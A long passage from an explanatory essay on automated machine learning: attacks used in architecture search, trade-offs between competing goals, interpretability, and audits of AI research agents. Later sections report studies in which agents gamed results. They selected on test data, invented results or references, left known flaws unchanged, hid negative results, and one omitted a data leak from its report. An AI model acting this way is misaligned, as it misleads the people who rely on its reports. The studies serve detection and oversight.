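Researchers have since added resistance to attack to the score, and *HERCULES* (2026) reviews several such methods. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Its search started from an existing network, NSGA-Net, and rewarded accuracy on both normal and attacked photographs. The attack was weak, changing the image in a single step. A stronger attack would have reduced almost every candidate's accuracy on attacked photographs to near zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack results count only photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack.

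| Test | NSGA-Net | Network from the search |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Weak attack used in the search | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Stronger attack with 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Standard set of strong attacks, after training on attacked images | 47.1% | 40.4% |

The search produced a network that was more resistant to the attack used in its score, but barely more resistant to a stronger one. When both networks were trained on attacked images, the new one did worse than the one the search started from. Valentim and colleagues think different training might suit their much larger network better. The new network did resist another type of image change better than NSGA-Net, by 71.0% to 60.8%.

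In preliminary runs, the search also found networks that scored well by giving every photograph the same label. A network that always answers "cat" classifies the cats correctly, and no attack can change its answer, so it looks perfectly robust on the photographs counted in the score. Valentim and colleagues added a rule to reject such networks. Simões and Correia had to guard against a similar problem, because a model that predicts "no" for everybody treats all groups equally.

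### Adding the missing goals to the search

One remedy is to include everything that matters in what the search optimises. If the hospital cares about missed deaths, fairness and speed, it can measure all three and have the search optimise for them. Some tools already include a model's simplicity in this way. This works well when people know what they want and can measure it. The hospital could have avoided its first mistake by making a missed death count for more than a false alarm.

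With several goals, however, there may be no single best model. Suppose the hospital measures both overall error and the gap between two groups in the share of deaths the model fails to predict, and the search finds two good candidates.

| Model | Error | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 6 points |
| B | 5% | 2 points |

With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on one goal and the search optimises the other. If the hospital allows a gap of at most 5 points, the search returns B, and if it allows 7, the search returns A. Weerts and colleagues point out that limits are hard to set in advance. Developers often borrow the "four-fifths rule", but it belongs to a narrow area of American employment law and concerns how often employers select people from different groups.

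A weighted sum combines the goals into one number:

$$\text{cost} = w \times \text{error} + (1-w) \times \text{gap}.$$

With $w = 0.9$, A scores 4.2 and B scores 4.7, so the search picks A, which has the lower score. With $w = 0.5$, A scores 5.0 and B scores 3.5, so it picks B. The two tie at $w = 0.8$, where one point of error counts as much as four points of gap. Choosing $w$ therefore means deciding whether to accept 100 more wrong predictions per 10,000 patients to cut the gap from six points to two, and the right choice can't be determined from the admissions data.

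*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that sensible weights are hard to choose without extensive knowledge of the problem. Simões and Correia gave performance a weight of 0.8 because this had produced the best trade-off in preliminary experiments. But judging which trade-off is best already requires a view of how much each goal matters. The best network in Valentim and colleagues' search had 87% normal accuracy and 33% accuracy under attack. It scored 0.80 with their chosen weighting, but would have scored 0.48 with equal weighting.

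Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose a third model, C, has an error of 4.6% and a gap of 4.5 points. It beats A on the gap and B on error, but its weighted sum is at least 4.5 for every $w$, while the lower of A's and B's sums is never more than 4.4, so minimising the sum never selects C. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a general limit of weighted sums.

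A third approach leaves the choice between goals until after the search. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates, and here it contains A, B and C. A fourth model with an error of 5% and a gap of 7 points would not be on the front, because A is better on both. Weerts and colleagues prefer this approach because people can see what they would give up for each improvement before they decide, and can change their minds without repeating the search.

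A front drawn from validation data can be wrong, though, and each added goal gives the search another noisy score to overfit. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned models for two goals on data about German credit applicants. When they extended a search of linear models from 200 configurations to 500, the front improved slightly on validation data but got worse on test data.

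### The choice that remains

Searching longer can remove the conflict. If the hospital found a model with an error of 4% and a gap of 2 points, it would dominate A, B and C, and nobody would have to choose between them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that this is common. It cites studies of public policy in which the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was often negligible, and suggests that conflicts look inevitable because people examine too few models. But Simões and Correia's results on the credit-card data show that a search can still end with a considerable trade-off.

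Where objectives still conflict, somebody has to pick a point on the front. In *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026), the researchers had to balance error against computing time. They chose each model by hand, near the bend in the front where saving more time began to reduce accuracy much more sharply. They considered automating the choice, but the fronts had different shapes and small amounts of noise could move the bend.

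*User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) assumes that people find it easier to compare two results than to state a weight. Its method shows the user pairs of outcomes and uses the answers to look for a preferred point on the front. At the hospital, somebody would choose between A and B, and the choice might depend on whether that person was a doctor, a manager or a patient from the group whose deaths the model misses more often. *FairRF* (2026), which compares a search for fair and effective models with 26 alternatives, leaves helping people understand such choices to future work.

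A Pareto front also leaves out any goal that nobody has measured. Amazon's team could weigh cluster size against coherence only after someone had noticed that the clusters were too small and added a measure of their size.

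## Loss of interpretability in the model and in how it was made

A single score also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the result. A doctor at the hospital might ask two questions that need separate answers: why the model puts a particular patient at high risk, and why the search returned this model rather than one of the others it tried.

A simple model can come from an opaque search. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, predicted high-ozone days from 72 features, such as the temperature at different times of day. They used an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of configurations, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats. One of the models it produced uses only five features, with no interactions between them, so a forecaster could draw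 it as five curves. But the curves don't show why the search selected these five features instead of five similar ones. The researchers say experts still have to check whether the selection makes sense.

Auto-sklearn has the opposite problem. It can supply a record of every configuration it tried, but it usually combines several pipelines into one model. The hospital could trace how Auto-sklearn chose each pipeline and still be unable to follow how the pipelines together produce a patient's risk estimate.

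Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that domain experts mostly want to understand the final model, while machine-learning researchers care more about the search that produced it.

### How automation favours opaque models

When the hospital's analyst gave both methods equal budgets, the best forest made 20 mistakes and the best logistic regression made 21. A person might well accept one more mistake in 500 for a model that fits on a page. A search that minimises mistakes returns the forest, because its score doesn't account for simplicity.

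Combining models makes predictions even harder to explain. Coors, Schalk and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automatic Componentwise Boosting* that AutoML tools build large ensembles because a mixture of models is more likely to work on most datasets without help from the user. If an ensemble averages 30 pipelines, each with its own way of preparing the data, an explanation of one prediction has to account for all 30.

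Constructed features can make even a simple model hard to interpret. Suppose the software compresses 300 columns of laboratory results into ten weighted combinations and fits a regression to them. The regression has only ten coefficients, but a doctor would not know what a high value of the fourth combination means for a patient.

### What simplicity costs

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas measured the trade-off by counting the features a model uses, the pairs of features that interact, and the features whose effect has no guaranteed direction. A feature's effect has a guaranteed direction if raising the feature never increases the prediction in some cases and decreases it in others. The table gives results for the ozone data, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The boosted additive model fits a curve for each feature and adds a few interactions.

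| Model | ROC AUC | Features | Interacting pairs | No guaranteed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned for score alone | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |
| Most accurate from the evolutionary search | 0.906 | 31 | 378 | 31 |
| Boosted additive model | 0.902 | 72 | About 20 | 72 |
| Penalised linear model | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-feature model from the search | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Random forest, untuned | 0.839 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |

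Going from 72 features to five lowered the score by 3.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The linear model lost only 2.1 points. The untuned random forest was as complex as XGBoost by these measures but scored lower than the five-feature model, so complexity doesn't guarantee a better score.

On another of the study's 20 datasets, which had 308 features, the best models from the evolutionary search averaged 0.860 while using 29% of the features. XGBoost averaged 0.864 using all of them. These comparisons probably favor the evolutionary search slightly. The researchers scored its whole Pareto front on the test data but only one tuned XGBoost model, so the search had more chances of a lucky result.

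Coors and colleagues built an AutoML system that adds complexity in stages:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{uni}}(x) + f_{\text{pint}}(x) + f_{\text{deep}}(x).$$

The first part contains a separate effect for each feature, the second adds interactions between pairs of features, and the third uses deep trees to capture the rest. On the standard Adult dataset, the three parts accounted for 53.6%, 28.6% and 17.9% of the reduction in error, so more than 80% of the improvement came from effects that a person can plot. The system was competitive with other AutoML tools on most of the benchmark datasets, although some tested versions included the opaque third part.

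Simple models can also perform much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025), which proposes an interpretable neural network, compares models on seven datasets using F1 averaged over the classes. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716, but on another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A single decision tree reached 0.932 on the second, so logistic regression did badly there more because of its form than because it is simple. However, a tree that scores this high may have too many branches to read.

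It is hard to know in advance which case applies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Standard measures of a dataset's complexity didn't help predict which method would do well. The hospital would have to try several simple models, with the same search effort as the complex ones, and compare the results.

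An automated pipeline could instead keep a complex model and explain its predictions afterwards, but *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* warns that these explanations can mislead when the model is too complex.

### Seeing into a search

Tools that explain a search use its record of configurations and validation scores. Many calculate how important each hyperparameter was, but "important" has several meanings, and *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four.

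| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Ablation | How the score changes as settings switch from their defaults to the chosen values |
| Sensitivity | How much the score varies when a setting varies over its range |
| Tunability | The best score available from tuning some settings and leaving the rest at their defaults |
| Optimiser bias | How far one search method falls short of the best result from any method |

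Suppose a neural network is 80% accurate at its default settings. Tuning one setting, either the learning rate or momentum, would raise that to 86%, and tuning both would raise it to 87%. A search happens to change only the learning rate. Ablation assigns all six points to the learning rate and none to momentum. Tunability assigns 3.5 points to each, because either one adds six points if tuned first and one point if tuned second. This average over every possible order is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain. Wever and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real search on a language-modelling task. Someone who saw only the ablation scores would wrongly conclude that momentum was not worth tuning.

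Sensitivity can also mislead because it depends on how many values a setting can take, and not on its default. Suppose two settings each add one point when set correctly, but one has two possible values and the other has ten. The first has a sensitivity of 0.25 and the second only 0.09, because a random draw seldom picks the right value out of ten. Their tunability is equal. If the defaults were already the best values, tunability would fall to zero for both, but sensitivity wouldn't change.

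Partial dependence shows how the score changes along the range of one setting. If $\hat{c}$ is a cheap model that predicts the validation loss, the partial dependence for value $v$ of setting $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{c}\left(v,\, \lambda^{(i)}_{-j}\right),$$

where $\lambda^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for all the other settings of configuration $i$. To draw the curve for tree depth, the software sets the depth to 4 in every recorded configuration, averages the predicted losses, and repeats this for 5, 6 and so on. Lindauer and colleagues point out that search records contain mostly configurations that performed well. If the search tried a depth of 4 a hundred times and a depth of 25 twice, the right-hand end of the curve is largely guesswork.

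All these calculations explain validation scores, luck included. They would explain an overtuned configuration just as readily as a good one.

Visual displays can show the search. *AutoAIViz* (Weidele, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) draws each pipeline as a line that crosses a series of vertical axes, one for each step or setting. *XAutoML* (2022) extends this design. It also adds a time-lapse of the pipelines the search built and a plot of the values it tried for each setting. The plotted points scatter evenly in a random search and gather around values that scored well in Bayesian optimisation.

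An AutoML researcher testing XAutoML watched a time-lapse of a search and saw it switch suddenly to very short pipelines near the end. A bug in the search program had forced it to pick the shortest pipeline available. The log file already contained the evidence, but the researcher noticed it only in the time-lapse, after less than two minutes of watching.

### Better understanding or only more trust

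The largest and most recent of these user studies, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), had 213 people adjust a simulated egg cooker. Bayesian optimisation recommended settings, and some tasks came with an explanation of which ones to change and within what range. With explanations, participants succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts, and reported better understanding and more confidence. The format of the explanation (a chart, a list of rules or a sentence) made no difference. But the explanations were also instructions, so people could succeed by following them without understanding the search. The task was also much simpler than judging a pipeline.

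In the XAutoML study, 36 participants viewed real AutoML output, first as the usual results in a notebook and then in the display. Each time, they rated their agreement with the same statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Average trust in models built by AutoML rose from 2.77 to 4.00, and agreement with "I have an idea what happened during the AutoML optimization" rose from 2.74 to 3.71. Among participants with expertise in the subject, trust rose by 1.15 points, understanding of the model by 1.27, and understanding of the search by only 0.53. Understanding the model may be a better reason to trust it than understanding the search.

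Participants gave these ratings of their own understanding, and everybody used the display second. Before seeing it, participants who knew less about machine learning tended to report understanding the model better. When the researchers asked these participants what the model did, they repeated the purpose of the project. Most of the subject experts later rejected the model that AutoML had recommended, after looking at its performance and at a small decision tree that imitated it. This is better evidence that the display helped them judge models than the ratings are.

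Explanations can also increase trust when they shouldn't. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the displays they trusted least. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that results vary across such studies. Even a display that improves understanding may not change what people do.

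### Reading the paper or reading the record

Some agents now run a whole research project and write it up as a paper, which may be all a reader sees. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They invented a task that neither system's language models could have seen. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape", determines whether the row should be accepted.

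In the first test, each system had to choose four benchmarks from 20 datasets with random code names, and had access to the best previous score on each. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist v2 named datasets in 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47.1% of its selections were from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the previous scores, that share dropped to 18.0%.

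To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had not trained on those labels should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest leakage. They found no such case in 20 runs of each system. (In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that the systems do access test data during training, but the paper contradicts this.) The researchers did find runs that had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with invented examples, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this. Four such runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%.

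To test Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test labels so that one measure would look better. Neither system consistently reported the better-looking measure. When one particular measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as F1, instead.

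The clearest fault was selective reporting. The researchers took five versions of each project, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data alike, and let each system choose one to take forward. They then reversed the test scores and left the others unchanged. Agent Laboratory picked the version with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, that share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, while the share of times it picked the version with the worst training and validation scores rose from zero to 49.0%. Both systems were using test data to choose between versions, so the reported test scores were likely to be too high.

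Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, and had a language model judge every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
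| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers planted examples by hand. They planted the leaks by editing the code and logs, which may have left no sign of them in the paper. They also added the logs and code at the same time, so the results don't show which helped more.

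Even with the full record, the reviewer flagged 30% of sound projects as faulty. If ten of 100 projects were faulty, it would catch about eight of them but also flag 27 sound ones.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer agents. In its ResearchArena project, three agents wrote 117 computer science papers. One automated reviewer read only the manuscripts. In a separate review, the three agents scored every paper with access to its code and results. Two of the researchers also checked each paper against its files.

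| Agent | Score from manuscript (0–10) | Score with files | Papers that don't match their files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about 5.42, the average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading conference. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Scores dropped when reviewers could also see the files, but this is weak evidence for the value of seeing them, because the two reviews used different reviewers and instructions. The human papers did not go through the second review, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. The hand check is more convincing, because it found papers with invented results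 and comparisons with methods that the agent had never run.

*Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (Treude, Poskitt and Hoda, 2026) argues that polished writing has become a weaker sign of careful work, so reviewers should spend more of their time on code and data.

### Whether logs make automation more transparent

People who build pipelines by hand often leave a worse record. The hospital's analyst overwrote most of 60 settings in a week, and nobody could find the errors in the civil war studies by reading the papers. Zhang and colleagues could count mismatches only because the agents' files still existed, and it would have been harder to catch a human team that had deleted its failed runs.

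This is a good argument about how a model was made. A complete log of an automated search is better evidence than an analyst's memory, although it won't make an ensemble of 30 pipelines any easier to read. But the log has to be complete, and the failures described so far suggest what it must contain:

- **Every attempt**, including failures and anything people tried by hand before the search, so that readers can discount the winning score. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes research records that keep the dead ends, and treats a record without any as a possible sign that somebody has tidied it.
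- **The data each attempt used**, down to the rows, and the time at which each column became available. This would reveal an undisclosed subset or a late column.
- **The code, software versions and random seeds**, so that somebody else can repeat the run.
- **Every score and how the system used it**, including each use of the test data and the rule that picked the winner.
- **A link from each published number to the run that produced it**, which would expose invented results.
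- **The decisions people made**, such as the metric, the search space and the time limit, with any later changes and the reasons for them.

A program the agent can't alter should write this log, because an agent that invents results could also invent log entries. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misconduct that the logs don't record.

The log should also include any reasons an agent gives for its choices, but those may not be the real reasons. Repeating the run with one thing changed is a better test of why the agent made a choice. Luo and colleagues learned why The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets by removing the previous scores from its instructions and running it again.

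## Decisions that nobody reviews, before and after release

A log can record every decision in a pipeline even if nobody has looked at them. A decision is unchecked if it affects the result and no person or independent test has approved it. It may still be sensible, but nobody finds out if it isn't.

Suppose the hospital gives its table to an agent, asks for a model that predicts deaths, and gets back a forest and a one-page report. Along the way, the agent might have made four decisions that the report doesn't mention:

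1. It split the admissions at random, although the hospital wants a model for next year's patients.
2. It dropped the column for the ward because there were too many different wards.
3. It filled in missing lactates with the average.
4. It excluded patients who had no recorded blood pressure.

The third is less harmless than it looks. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so a missing value often means that the patient looked well, and filling in the average makes these patients look moderately ill. The fourth could do more damage. Suppose 150 of the 2,500 patients died, and 500 have no recorded blood pressure, including 60 who died before anyone could write one down. Excluding those 500 leaves 90 deaths among 2,000 patients. The death rate falls from 6% to 4.5%, and the model isn't trained on the patients who die fastest. The validation data don't include them either,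 so the validation score doesn't reflect the model's errors on them.

Some decisions come from a library's defaults rather than from a person or an agent. Scikit-learn's `ColumnTransformer`, which applies different preparation steps to different columns, drops every column the user doesn't mention. In pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, `groupby` leaves out rows whose group is missing. If the hospital calculates death rates by referring clinic, patients who came by ambulance and have no clinic disappear from the results. Both defaults are documented, but neither produces an error, and a reviewer who reads the finished code will find no line that mentions dropping anything.

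### Which patients to learn from

An agent also has to decide which past cases match the prediction people need. Suppose 100 patients arrived with the same recorded features. Doctors sent 80 to intensive care, where four died, and 20 to an ordinary ward, where four died. The overall death rate was 8%, but the rate without intensive care was 20%. A hospital deciding who needs intensive care should use the 20% figure. A model trained on all 100 patients would predict 8%, which might lead the hospital to withhold the treatment that had kept deaths down.

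Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models notice this problem. They write the correct target as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\, T=0],$$

where $X$ is a patient's features, $T=0$ means that the patient did not get the treatment, $Y$ is the recorded outcome and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without treatment. The right-hand side says to train on untreated patients. This works only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features would have fared equally well without treatment. Doctors who send the sickest patients to intensive care for reasons missing from the table would break that assumption.

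Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past decisions had affected the outcomes. When the instructions gave no hint of this problem, the six older models never handled it correctly in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the instructions specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, nearly every response was correct. For the newer models, a plain description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes was almost always enough.

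When the newer models were given no hint, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but didn't deal with it in the code. A careful reader of the explanation could have caught this. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and a language model did most of the scoring, so the exact rates may not apply to a real agency.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's irony

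People could review all these decisions, but automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output too readily, makes them less likely to do it well. Expertise doesn't necessarily protect against it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer's help. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the computer's help. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expert will catch whatever the software misses.

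The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to do the rest and watch the machine. But people learn to do hard tasks partly by doing easy ones. If the agent splits the data and fills in missing values, the hospital's analyst must still judge whether it did so properly, but gets less and less of the practice that such judgement requires.

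A small study suggests that delegating work to an agent already leads people to produce more but understand less. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, so they finished less. Each person took part in only one session, so the study can't show whether skills decline over time, as Bainbridge's argument predicts.

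### Experts who followed a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 people experienced in estimating causes and effects from data. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether the programme raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity.

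The participants had to make four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the options for each.

| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time | Compare levels and adjust for other differences |
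| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |

Both options were defensible in every case. For each participant and each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the participants. The agent had to argue honestly for that option and switch if the data clearly supported the other one. The participants then made a recommendation to the board, and the agent's preference about that recommendation was also assigned at random.

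On the four analytical decisions, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7% of the time when it agreed.

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could have been due to chance. But the four earlier coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a manager who reviewed only the recommendation would miss important earlier influences on it.

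The participants' explanations would not have helped the manager much either. More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. In their explanations, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The decisions had no wrong option, so these results don't show that the experts accepted bad advice. Many of them may not have had an opinion. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Taking a reasonable suggestion is a sensible way to save time, but it becomes harmful when someone else treats the expert's signature as evidence of independent judgement.

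The study has other limitations. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which agents don't normally do so consistently. There was only one task, the data were synthetic, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. But an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, the agent would probably push every team in the same direction, so their matching conclusions could look like independent confirmation, much as a shared default makes separate projects repeat the same error.

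The study also contains evidence in favour of using the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and they had chosen to do so, as 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) explains. The percentages correspond to about six people out of 11 and three out of 50. Some of this large gap may reflect who chose to work without the agent. If the rest is real, the agent prevented many mistakes in carrying out the analysis while quietly settling most of the choices about what to analyse.

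### Faults that agents find and leave in place

An agent working alone often reviews its own output, which could replace some human checking if the agent acted on what it found. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 complete research runs. Eight agents each attempted the same 100 tasks, which the researchers built from published scientific papers. Without human help, the agents planned the work, searched the literature, ran code, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it.

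Experts decided what counted as a fault by reading whole runs, including the logs, code, data and reports, and writing down whatever went wrong. They grouped these problems into 45 types. Three experts then labelled 50 runs independently and revised the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

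A language-model agent labelled all 800 runs. It could open files and run code, and it had to cite specific evidence for each fault, such as a line in a log. On the 50 runs that the experts had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75. A simpler judge that saw only the transcript reached 0.53 and missed more faults, because many appear only when someone compares the report with the files.

| Fault | Share of runs |
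|---|---|
| Finding a serious flaw but reporting the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| Claiming too much or hiding negative results | 78.1% |
| Describing a method that the code doesn't follow | 72.1% |
| Circular validation or a similar shortcut | 69.0% |

Circular validation means testing a claim in a way that can't prove it wrong. At the hospital, an agent might generate artificial patients who die whenever their lactate is above 4, train a model on them, and then test it on more patients generated by the same rule to "confirm" that lactate predicts death. The model would do very well, but only because the agent had written that rule into the data.

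In one run, an agent compared simple and complex models for predicting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would need. It split the data correctly by time and reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained only 7.6% of the variation in demand, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent wrote that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison with very little work, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract.

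These rates are less precise than their decimal places imply. In the 50 test runs, the experts had not found about 15% of the faults that the judge reported. Fei and colleagues are also less confident about the group of faults that includes the most common one, because human experts had more trouble agreeing on them. Agents had limited time and computing power, and some may have run out before they could fix what they had found. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended, with no score to show whether the agent was making progress, so agents that build ordinary prediction models may behave differently.

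The agents differed much more in how often they invented results. The judge found invented results in three of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max, but agents based on strong and weak models alike left known flaws in place. Fei and colleagues suggest that a program could refuse to accept a report until the agent had changed either the result or the claim. They have not tested this, and it would help only with flaws the agent had already written down.

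### Eight examples from the validation data

An unchecked decision can also cause leakage without the agent noticing. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve a classifier using at most six evaluations. For one candidate, Codex added 80 examples to the 200 in the training data. This candidate classified 90 of the 120 validation cases correctly, compared with 86 for the original.

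Codex chose the candidate and reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. But eight of the 80 added examples were slightly altered copies of validation records, a fact the final report omitted. Codex had noticed that the training data grew from 200 to 280 examples, but not where the new ones came from.

The candidate led by only four cases, so the eight leaked examples could account for its whole lead. They might also have had no effect, since a difference of four in 120 could easily arise by chance. To find out, somebody would have to remove the eight examples and retrain the model.

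The researchers then repeated the task with a review program that made Codex trace the added examples to their source before reporting. This time Codex found the eight, told the user, and kept the original classifier. The researchers ran the task, which they adapted from a publicly reported problem, once with the review and once without. The comparison shows that the failure can happen and that tracing data can reveal it, but not how often either occurs.

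### How scheduled retraining spreads a bad input

Once the hospital retrains automatically, a fault that would have affected only one model before release can enter every later version. Suppose the laboratory switches from reporting lactate in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre. Each value becomes about nine times as large, so a healthy patient's lactate of 1 appears in the table as 9.

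On 1 April, the retraining program adds March's admissions to the training data, builds a new model and compares it with the old one on recent patients. Some of these patients also have lactate values in the wrong units, and only the new model was trained on such values. It probably scores better, partly because it has adapted to the fault, so the program releases it.

In June, somebody notices and switches the units back. The wards now send correct values, but the model was trained on a mixture of units, so its predictions can still be wrong. The hospital has to correct three months of records and retrain the model. If other programs use the same table, their models need checking too.

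In a fault of learning, the software works as designed but the model learns something wrong from its data, and repairing the input doesn't repair the model. In an ordinary software fault, a program doesn't do what its designers intended, and it usually recovers once somebody fixes the code or replaces the bad file. The two need different checks, because a good validation score provides little protection against a server crash, and a server can run all year without crashing while it delivers bad predictions.

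### Outages at Google and Cloudflare

Ordinary software faults may cause most outages in machine-learning systems. *How ML Breaks* (Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, 2020) reviewed a decade of outages in one large pipeline at Google. Of 96 outages, 60 had causes not specific to machine learning, such as programs running in the wrong order or incorrectly joining data from different sources.

The other 36, or 38%, are still a substantial share. The review probably undercounts machine-learning faults, because engineers only write up incidents they notice. A crash is obvious, but a model that gets slightly worse each month may never appear in the records. The results also come from one company's pipeline, so the proportions could be very different at another organisation.

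Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a file for a machine-learning model. According to the company's account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the model estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new list of the features the model needed, and Cloudflare sent the list to machines across its network.

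That morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The program that read the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the model normally used. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the program crashed, and many websites showed error pages.

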